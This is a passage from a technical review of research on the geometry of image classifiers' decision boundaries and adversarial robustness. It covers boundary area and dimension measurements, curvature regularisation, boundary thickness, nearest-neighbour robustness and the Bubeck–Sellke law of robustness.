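- small cubes around the training pictures;
- small cubes around boundary points that lie on straight lines between training pictures of different classes.

The measurements for the whole cube were too noisy to be useful. For the other two, they trained ten networks at each setting on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. They varied dropout, which randomly switches off a share of the neurons in the last hidden layer during training. SGD in the table is ordinary gradient descent on small random batches.

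| Network | Dropout with best test accuracy | Area near training pictures | Area between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST, SGD | Highest usable rate | Falls throughout | Rises throughout |
| Convolutional, MNIST, Adam | About 0.4 | Lowest at 0.3 | Mostly rises |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 to 0.4 | Lowest near 0.3 | Rises slightly |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Levels off from 0.3 | Lowest at 0.2 to 0.3 | Rises slightly, noisy |
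| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | About 0.1 | Lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | Falls |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | About 0.1 | Lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | Rises |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | Where area between classes peaks | Falls throughout | Rises, then falls |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Peaks near 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35 | Rises and falls repeatedly | Lowest at the accuracy peaks |

In the convolutional networks, the boundary's area near the training pictures was lowest at or slightly before the dropout rate with the best accuracy. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that smoother boundaries lead to better performance when the architecture suits the data. However, the boundary's area between the classes generally rose as the area near the training pictures fell. The fully connected networks had no consistent pattern.

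Training length is a possible confound, because the convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 trained for 30 passes without dropout and 80 at the highest dropout rate. Burfitt and colleagues observe that after long training, gradients can shrink to zero at points away from the boundary, which makes the attack less effective. Failed attacks could therefore account for some of the fall in measured area.

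It is also unclear how much the measurement near the training pictures depends on the shape of the surface. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each small cube extends 0.05 from the picture along every axis. A random point in it is at a Euclidean distance of about 1.6 from the picture, but has moved only about 0.03 in the direction of the nearest boundary. The attack then changes each coordinate by at most 0.0025, a Euclidean distance of at most 0.14. To a first approximation, the measurement counts the training pictures that already had a boundary very close by. A low figure would then mean that there are few such pictures, which could be true even if the surface is complicated.

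Whether small area favours walls or a sheet depends on where one measures it. In the striped example with a = 100, the walls are almost nine times as long as the sheet in total. But within 0.01 of the data, the sheet is nearly six times as long as the walls, because that region contains the whole sheet, about 1.02 long, and only 0.18 of the walls' length. If anything, the result for convolutional networks favours walls, since the more accurate networks tended to have less boundary near their training pictures. That result compares trained networks with one another, though, and all of them could have had boundaries of the same general kind.

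### The dimension of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues instead measured the regions on either side of the boundary. The participation ratio was about 3,060 for the images they made from noise. They also estimated dimension from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each image and its two nearest neighbours, using the fact that on a d-dimensional surface the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ. This estimate was at least 500 for the images made from noise and about 20 for photographs of one class.

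They treat the photographs as standing for the human concept and call the difference "exponential misalignment", since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

They tested whether this difference is related to fragility by comparing 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to about 71% or more. The more robust networks had class regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 by the participation ratio and 150 by the neighbour method. The search also had to move further from noise to reach them. In the most robust networks, a few of the lowest-dimensional regions produced recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer. A set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

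Dimension alone does not determine distance, as their own simplified model shows. For a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid of typical radius R, placed at random, the expected squared distance from a random point is about

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

When d = n, the first term disappears and the distance depends only on R. A ball of radius 1 has full dimension, but a random point in the cube is typically more than 21 away from it. With the radii that Salvatore and colleagues chose, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as d grew. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still four times the largest perturbation that the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows.

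An online critic repeated the measurements and objected that the estimates depend on where the search starts. Starting from images of a uniform colour instead of noise, the critic got about 3 dimensions by the participation ratio and 13 by the neighbour method. A uniform colour has three adjustable numbers, so the starting images alone would give the first figure, just as random noise alone would give about 3,072.

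The differences in estimated dimension between robust and fragile networks are real, but they may mostly reflect how far the search travels. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny step, so the final images are almost the original noise and keep its high dimension. A robust network needs a much longer search, which can add the same patterns to many images and lower the estimate. The estimate would then fall with distance even if it gave no separate information about the region's shape.

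The critic also questioned the human side of the comparison. A photograph of a cat with faint noise still looks like a cat, and the noise can point in any of the 3,072 directions. The set of images that a person would call a cat therefore also has full dimension. When the critic added noise to pictures but kept them recognisable, both estimators gave about 250 dimensions.

Salvatore and colleagues come closest to an answer in an appendix to the original paper, where they start the search from natural pictures. The distances correlate strongly with those from noise and are slightly shorter. This supports using noise to compare how close class regions are, but does not provide a new estimate of their dimension.

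*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier method that does not depend on the spread of the starting images. It took a training picture of another class and searched for the class region only within a random d-dimensional slice through that picture. Two flat subspaces of an n-dimensional space generally meet once their dimensions add up to at least n, so if the search first succeeds reliably at d dimensions, the class region has an effective dimension of about n − d. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this was also more than 3,000.

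Fort and colleagues, by contrast, found that networks with higher-dimensional regions coped better with random noise and with 15 kinds of image corruption. Dimension was also higher in wider networks and in those trained on more data, and lower in networks trained on random labels. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because resistance to noise is different from resistance to attacks and the methods measure different things. But they make it hard to treat high dimension in itself as the cause of fragility.

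Like the search from noise, this method can't distinguish walls from a sheet, because a random line through a picture eventually crosses almost any flat boundary, whether the boundary is 0.3 or 10 away from the picture.

### Observations that would separate walls from a sheet

The two boundaries differ in their orientation relative to the data, which *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* recommends studying alongside distance. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues came closest to a direct test, with artificial data much like the cube example. They alternated the two classes across twelve positions spaced 10 units apart along one direction. In a second direction, they shifted one class by +ε and the other by −ε. The other 98 directions contained only noise. A network could separate the classes with eleven walls across the first direction or with one flat sheet perpendicular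 to the second.

When ε was 0, the data did not vary at all in the second direction, so that direction was off-manifold. Training produced walls, although it could have produced a dimpled sheet. The network remained almost insensitive to the second direction until ε reached about 0.2. When ε rose above 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the flat sheet, although walls could have been about ten times further from the data. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, and changing the random start made no difference.

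So training produced a boundary along the data only once the off-manifold direction carried some information about the class. This is evidence against dimpling as a general tendency, and it fits the explanations based on faint but useful features. In the experiments of Melamed and colleagues, however, default starting weights were enough to give a nearby boundary. The scale of the data may partly explain the difference, because the positions here ran from −60 to 50, so the slope left over from the starting weights would matter less.

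Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also measured the distance from real images to the boundary, treating coarse and fine patterns separately. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in the coarse directions and far away in the fine ones. When they swapped the coarse and fine components of every image and trained new networks, the distances largely swapped too, so the difference came mainly from the data, not the architecture. On CIFAR-10, the distances were similar for coarse and fine patterns.

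They then removed the fine patterns from the CIFAR-10 training pictures, keeping a quarter of the components. This left 2,304 directions in which no training picture varied. A network trained on these pictures had a boundary far away in the removed directions, yet its accuracy on the original test pictures was only about 3 percentage points lower than usual. A network trained on normal pictures relied on the fine patterns and scored only 27.45% on filtered pictures, but it lost its sensitivity to those patterns after a few more training passes on the filtered pictures.

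This is good evidence that training does not pull the boundary towards the data in every off-manifold direction, but it does not rule out a sheet in the remaining 768 directions. If k is about 20, nearly 750 of those are still off-manifold, and photographs may vary slightly in many of them.

The tube method could test this further on pictures with a known manifold, such as the generated letters that Stutz and colleagues used, by measuring the boundary's area in thin layers at increasing distances from the manifold. Walls would have about the same area per unit of volume in every layer, while a sheet would have nearly all its area in the layers closest to the data. Burfitt and colleagues used only one size of cube for each network and dataset, so their results do not include this comparison, and neither do those of the other studies discussed here.

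## Whether robustness needs a simpler or a more complex boundary

A robust classifier has to label a photograph correctly both as it is and after any small change. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of two groups of points, each point surrounded by a square that represents the changes an attacker may make. A straight line separates the points but cuts through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids every square has to wind between them, which suggests that robustness needs a more complex boundary. Yet researchers who compared fragile and robust networks found that the outputs of the robust ones vary more smoothly, which conflicts with the first finding only if a smooth boundary is also a simple one.

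### Robust boundaries that need more capacity

Mądry and colleagues tested their idea by repeatedly doubling the size of a very small network for handwritten digits. The small networks learned the digits well in normal training, but after adversarial training they gave the same answer for every picture. Larger networks could learn from the attacked pictures. In 2017, their best network for CIFAR-10 got 87.3% of ordinary test pictures right and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with projected gradient descent (PGD). The most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared in 2026 reached about 71% or more under attack, well below the 95% or so that normal training gives on clean pictures.

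The failure of the small networks doesn't prove that they had no room for a robust boundary, since training might simply have missed one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give an example where the extra capacity is necessary. Let one class lie on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a circle of radius 3 with the same centre. In the plane, the boundary of a ReLU network consists of straight segments. To withstand every change up to ε, it has to stay between the radii 1 + ε and 3 − ε, and the number of segments must be at least

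π / arccos( (1 + ε) / (3 − ε) ).

| Robustness required, ε | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest straight segments | 3 | 4 | 8 | 23 | 71 |

A triangular boundary is enough to separate the circles. The most robust boundary is a circle of radius 2, which is smooth and has a one-line formula. A ReLU network can only approximate that circle with a polygon. As the required robustness grows, the polygon needs more sides and its corners become blunter, so the boundary becomes both smoother and more complex, if complexity means the number of flat pieces.

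Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for spheres in n dimensions, the number of linear regions a network needs grows exponentially with n. In 100 dimensions, a network whose boundary stays within 0.1 of the midway sphere needs more than 10³³ linear regions. But a network with about 2,400 neurons can produce far more than that by approximating the square of each coordinate with 24 straight line segments and adding up the results. So the theorem shows that robustness can require many more linear regions, but not that it requires an impossibly large network.

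### Simple classifiers that cannot be robust

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, distinguishes three reasons why robust classifiers might be hard to obtain. Learning one might take more examples or more computation, or the classifier itself might have to be more complex. He constructs two tasks to show that robustness can require a more complex classifier even with unlimited data and computing time.

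In the first task, an input has n numbers, each +1 or −1, and each number independently matches the sign of the class with probability 0.51. With n = 100,000, adding up the numbers gives a nearly perfect classifier, because the sum favors the right class by 2,000 on average and chance typically shifts it by about 316. But an attacker who changes every number by 0.03 can shift the sum by 3,000, which nearly always reverses the answer. Rounding each number to +1 or −1 before adding undoes any such change. The boundary is then a staircase with an enormous number of flat faces instead of a single plane.

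Nakkiran proves that if the attacker can change each number by up to one half, every linear classifier fails on at least a fixed share of inputs, however many numbers each input contains. Using fewer of the numbers makes a linear classifier more robust but less accurate. A classifier that uses only one number can't be fooled by such changes, but it is right just 51% of the time. Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in real networks may likewise come from the kind of classifier people train and not from the task.

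Rounding is a fairly small addition, so Nakkiran's second task makes the gap much larger. The input is a string of random bits z plus one extra number, and the class is g(z), where g takes exponential time to compute. The extra number is ε when the class is 1 and 0 when the class is 0. A classifier that uses this number is always right, but an attacker can erase the number with a change of size ε, so a robust classifier has to compute g.

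The choice resembles the one in Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' artificial data, between a simple but fragile boundary and a more intricate one. Nakkiran admits that a function as hard as g is unlikely to occur in nature. His example therefore shows that a gap is possible, but its size for photographs remains an empirical question.

Adversarial training may also fail to find the more complex boundary. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes artificial data in which some coordinates arranged the classes in five alternating slabs and others in seven. When the allowed perturbations were small, adversarially trained networks relied only on the five-slab coordinates. Only a classifier that used both kinds of coordinates could withstand larger perturbations, and adversarial training against these perturbations produced networks that did no better than guessing.

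### The threshold R*

In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones propose a way to determine the perturbation size at which the boundary has to become more complex. It depends only on the training images, not on any network.

1. Take a picture x and its n nearest neighbours from one other class, which means 3,072 neighbours for CIFAR-10. Together these are n + 1 points, and unless they are specially arranged, a flat boundary can separate x from all the others.
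2. Form the convex hull of the neighbours, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and measure the distance from x to it.
3. If an attacker moves x onto the hull and the picture keeps its label, no flat boundary can separate it from the neighbours any more. At least one bend is necessary.
4. R* is the smallest such distance over all pictures and all other classes.

They compare R* with R/2, where R is the distance between the two closest training pictures of different classes. If the radius is larger than R/2, the balls around those two pictures overlap, so no classifier can correctly classify every point in both.

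| Dataset | R/2 | R* |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.199 | 1.654 |

(A second table in the same work gives 1.003 and 0.525 for house numbers.) On the digits and the clothing, R* is larger than R/2, so we can't tell from it whether robust training needs a more complex boundary. On the other two datasets, perturbations between R* and R/2 require extra bends in the boundary, if the perturbed pictures keep their labels.

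That proviso is doubtful. Kienitz and colleagues looked at the 132 hull points that lie within R/2 of a CIFAR-10 picture. Most were strongly blurred versions of the original, with no recognisable object. Training a network to call such a blur "cat" amounts to adding a wrong label. R* then marks the point where robust training starts to introduce label noise, and a more complex boundary beyond that point would fit the noise.

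To test this, they added 26,608 hull points to the CIFAR-10 training set. Test accuracy fell when each point had its original picture's label and rose slightly when it had the neighbours' label. On house numbers, both versions lowered accuracy. The drop on CIFAR-10 fits the label-noise explanation, but the rise suggests that some hull points contain usable information about the other class.

They also examined 13 published robust networks. In the four they report in the main text, between 79% and 94% of the 132 hull points received the original picture's class, compared with 50% to 62% after normal training of the same designs. They conclude that robust networks have more complex boundaries. The evidence for this is thin, because each point that keeps the original class shows only that one flat piece isn't enough nearby, and the normally trained networks also gave at least half the points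 that class. A network whose output changes slowly would also give a picture and a nearby blur the same label.

R* is a Euclidean distance, while the usual CIFAR-10 limit applies separately to each number in the picture. Changing every number by 8/255 moves the picture a distance of about 1.74, three times R*. An attacker within the limit may still be unable to reach the hull, because blurring a picture may require large changes to a few pixels, such as those along edges.

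People's judgements also set a limit on how robust a classifier should be. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who used robust networks to find changes of length 30 to ImageNet pictures, which are typically about 130 apart. Random changes of that length had no effect on what people saw in the pictures, but the changes found with the networks did, so a classifier that kept its old answer after those changes would be wrong.

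### Classes that are far enough apart for a smooth classifier

The closest CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes are 2.751 apart, and this is enough to guarantee that a smooth and robust classifier exists for the training set. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves the general result, that classes at least 2r apart can be separated by a function whose local Lipschitz constant is 1/r, with every answer correct up to distance r. For cats and dogs, one such function is

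f(x) = (distance to the nearest dog − distance to the nearest cat) / 2r.

A step of length 1 changes each distance by at most 1, so it changes f by at most 1/r. At a cat, the first distance is at least 2r and the second is 0, so f is at least 1 and the boundary is at least r away. With 2r = 2.751, the slope never exceeds 0.73 and the margin is at least 1.375. That is more than four times the distance of about 0.3 at which Shamir and colleagues' attacks succeeded on a trained network.

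The fragility of trained networks therefore doesn't come from cats and dogs being too close together. But the function above refers to particular training pictures, and a new cat may be closer to a dog in the training set than to any cat. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studies classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, whose robustness is easy to certify, and concludes that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalise well, which makes the amount of training data very important.

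### Curvature regularisation

If smoothness helps, penalising a lack of it should make a network robust without adversarial training. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues first trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for 20 more passes on adversarial examples. Its boundary became flatter and moved further from the pictures. The loss, which measures the network's error, also curved much less sharply as the input changed.

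They then worked out how this curvature limits robustness. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the answer changes, g the length of the loss gradient, and ν the largest curvature of the loss. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the picture, the distance to the boundary is at least

(g/ν) × ( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 ).

With g = c = 1, this distance is close to 1 when there is hardly any curvature, 0.5 when ν = 4, and 0.2 when ν = 40. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the most curved direction.

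The training method CURE penalises the difference between the gradient at a picture and the gradient a short step away. It needs two gradient computations per training step, while a strong attack needs about ten. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that can change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

| Network and test pictures | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
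| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the benefit of adversarial training without training the network on adversarial images. Longer attacks reduced the wide network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that used no gradients was less effective. Both results make it less likely that the network seemed robust only because PGD had failed to find its weaknesses.

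This is good evidence that a smoother loss makes a network more robust, but a smoother loss doesn't necessarily mean a smoother boundary. Suppose f is linear, so the boundary is flat, and the loss for a cat is the usual log(1 + e⁻ᶠ). At a given value of f, the loss's curvature along the gradient is then proportional to the square of the slope of f. For a cat with f = 5, the curvature is about 0.66 if the slope is 10 and about 6,600 if the slope is 1,000. A penalty on the loss's curvature would therefore discourage the steep off-manifold slope of the data-following view, even if the boundary were flat.

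One measurement fits this explanation. If f is linear, the loss curves only along its gradient. In the real network, the cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction rose from 0.43 before adversarial training to 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, both with about 90% accuracy on clean pictures. Under attack, one kept 44.71% accuracy and the other 0.0%. Their loss surfaces looked alike when the researchers varied the weights, but differed when they varied the input. The robust network's loss had a wide, flat valley around each picture, while the fragile network's valley was narrow and steep because its output changed more quickly with the picture.

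### Boundary thickness

A margin measures the distance from an input to the boundary, but not how abruptly the network's output changes there. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a way to measure this abruptness. They draw a straight line from a picture to an adversarial example of it and measure the length of the part where the probability of the original class exceeds that of the attack's target class by an amount within a set range, between 0 and 0.75 in most of their experiments. The boundary thickness is the average of this length.

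For a linear classifier with two classes, the thickness is ln 7 / ‖w‖, where ln 7 is about 1.95 and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes the boundary ten times thinner without moving it. Thickness therefore describes the network's output near the boundary, and we can infer little from it alone about the boundary's shape or position.

Boundary thickness is still related to tilting. Among linear classifiers that give every training example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1, the one with the smallest weights has the widest margin. Yang and colleagues prove that larger weights, which mean a thinner boundary, allow a greater worst-case tilt away from this widest-margin classifier. If the data don't vary in some direction, a weight vector twice the minimum length allows a tilt of 60°.

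On CIFAR-10, networks trained without weight decay had the thinnest boundaries, and those trained with weight decay had thicker ones. Mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of two pictures and of their labels, gave the thickest. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures increased in the same order. In adversarially trained networks, thickness also distinguished more robust networks from less robust ones, while the average margin did not.

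Yang and colleagues then tried to thicken the boundary further by also mixing pictures with pure noise, which they labelled as an eleventh class. Compared with ordinary mixup, this raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 78.5% to 83.6%, and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 2.0% to 11.7%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 96.0% to 94.4%. The gain under attack is small beside what adversarial training or CURE achieved, so a boundary that is thick in this sense is far from enough to resist attacks.

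Yang and colleagues also repeated Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled adversarial examples. As the attacked network's boundary got thicker, a new network trained on the adversarial examples made from it learned less about normal pictures. This would follow if a thick boundary leaves less room for faint, non-robust features. Yang and colleagues think that normal training produces simple, thin boundaries and that a thicker boundary is harder to fit between the classes, so they too consider the smoother classifier more demanding.

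### The boundary midway between the classes

With enough training examples, the function built from the nearest cat and the nearest dog has a boundary close to the decision axis, midway between the classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell treat this axis as the ideal boundary because it makes the smallest distance to the data as large as possible. However, the axis depends on how one measures distance. For spheres of radius 1 and 3, the Euclidean axis is the sphere of radius 2, at a distance of 1 from both. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, the axis comes much closer to the inner sphere at some points, with a Euclidean gap of only about 0.05 in 3,072 dimensions. No single boundary is therefore best against both attacks that limit Euclidean distance and attacks that limit the change in each coordinate.

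How many examples does it take to get a robust boundary? Let ρ be the smallest distance from the data manifold to the decision axis, and suppose that every point of the manifold is within δ of a training example of its own class. An attacker moves a point by up to ε, where ε is less than ρ. The attacked point is then at most ε + δ from an example of the right class and at least 2ρ − ε from every example of a wrong class. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is therefore right whenever

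δ ≤ 2(ρ − ε).

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training as a method that guarantees the right answer within distance ρ of each training example and nothing beyond. The attacked point has to lie inside one of those balls, which requires

δ ≤ ρ − ε.

The second condition requires examples to be twice as close together, which takes about 2ᵏ times as many examples on a k-dimensional manifold. For two parallel flat manifolds, the exact ratio is 2ᵏ / (1 + ε)^(k/2) when ρ = 1, which is always more than 2^(k/2). With k = 20 and ε = 0.5, training on balls needs about 18,000 times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour method.

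Neither condition involves n, but when the codimension is high, the guarantee can cover every ordinary input and still miss almost all of the space through which an attacker can move. Suppose the manifold is flat and two-dimensional, with examples on a square grid just dense enough for the balls around them to cover it. The balls then fill at most a fraction π/n of the tube of the same radius around the manifold, which is about 3% in 100 dimensions and about 0.1% in 3,072.

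A nearest-neighbour classifier avoids this problem because its boundary extends away from a well-sampled manifold, like the walls in the cube. If the manifold is flat, a perpendicular step away from it doesn't change which of the manifold's examples is closest.

The experiments with two planes agree with the theory. With 450 training examples, a nearest-neighbour classifier withstood every attack in the test, while an adversarially trained network was still easy to fool, especially in higher codimensions. With 6,498 examples, the network became more robust, but still less so than the nearest-neighbour classifier. Networks trained normally on the two circles also became steadily less robust as the codimension increased. Over 85% of the perturbations on the circles were within 10° of perpendicular to the data, but this is weak evidence for a boundary that follows the data, because the shortest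 path between the circles is also perpendicular.

On handwritten digits, the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy under perturbations of up to 0.5 per pixel that reduced a robust network to 0%. But the attack had been designed for the network. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every picture the same grey, so no classifier can be 78% accurate against all such changes. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed an attack for the nearest-neighbour classifier, it succeeded, and many of the resulting pictures had begun to look like other digits.

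The theorem also models adversarial training pessimistically, by assuming that a network can behave arbitrarily outside the balls. Real networks tend to vary slowly, so they may still classify points correctly some distance beyond the balls. But the planes show that this tendency is unreliable when the codimension is high.

### The number of weights a smooth fit needs

Nearest-neighbour classification has an obvious cost. For CIFAR-10, the classifier has to store 50,000 pictures of 3,072 numbers each, or 153.6 million numbers. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that under certain conditions a smooth fit can't use many fewer. If a function with p adjustable weights fits N noisy examples in n dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

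√(Nn / p).

Fitting the labels takes about N weights, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays small as n grows takes about Nn. Here is a short outline of the proof for random labels of +1 and −1.

1. Isoperimetry is the assumption that on high-dimensional data, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is almost always close to its average value. Data spread evenly over a sphere have this property.
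2. A function that fits the labels has to be near +1 on many examples and near −1 on many others, so it is far from its average on at least one of these groups. For any one function chosen in advance, the chance of this happening to match all the labels is at most about exp(−Nn/L²).
3. A network with p weights of limited size can represent only about exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about Nn/L², which rearranges to the law.

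The table applies the formula to N = 50,000, leaving out the unknown constants. The third column replaces n with a manifold dimension of 20. Distances are relative to the overall size of the data.

| Weights, p | Least Lipschitz constant, n = 3,072 | With 20 in place of n |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 4.5 |
| 1.65 million | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| 153.6 million | 1.0 | 0.08 |

Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels with a network of 1.65 million weights, which would thus need a function about ten times as steep as a network of 153.6 million weights would need. The two answers are compatible because a robust function can be smoother than a fragile one and still require a much larger network. Describing a gentle slope around many separate examples takes more weights than cutting between them steeply.

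The law is nearly as strong as it can be. Random examples on a sphere are far enough apart that a smooth bump of height +1 or −1 can be centered on each one, and the sum of the bumps fits any labels without a steep slope. This function needs N(n + 1) parameters, because each of the N examples has n coordinates and one label. Bubeck and Sellke cover the rest of the trade-off by first projecting the examples onto fewer dimensions, which reduces the number of parameters but moves the examples closer together, making the slopes steeper.

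However, a function with a large Lipschitz constant can still have a large margin if it is steep only in the empty space halfway between the classes. Bubeck and Sellke cite an earlier result about robustness itself, which shows that any family of classifiers that can robustly fit every labelling of every well-separated set of N points must have a capacity of order Nn. Capacity here means the number of points the family can label in every possible way. Real labels follow patterns, so a classifier for photographs doesn't need to fit every labelling.

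The law depends on the assumption of noise. Without noise, a small network might be able to represent a smooth function that makes no errors, and the law would not rule this out. The law's conclusion also doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. The result depends on the measure of smoothness too. For two-layer networks, smoothness measured by the Barron norm has no such trade-off with size.

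*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) later removed the assumption about the data, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives one of the resulting bounds for general bounded data as order N^(1/n), which is hardly more than 1 for CIFAR-10. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original √(Nn/p) bound for a wider class of distributions with heavier tails, but needs an extra condition on capacity. It is unknown whether photographs satisfy any of these conditions.

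In a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that the smallest network that classifies all perturbed pictures correctly is bigger than the smallest that gets most of them right. He expected adversarial training to work with enough capacity and data. Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with the digit networks of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million weights, while the old rule of one weight per example predicts tens of thousands.

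Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion weights, at least ten times as many as robust networks had at the time. They call this estimate speculative. It depends almost entirely on the effective dimension of the images, which they assume is in the thousands. If the dimension is instead about 40, as Pope and colleagues measured, 14 million images would require only about 560 million weights, which robust networks already had in 2021.
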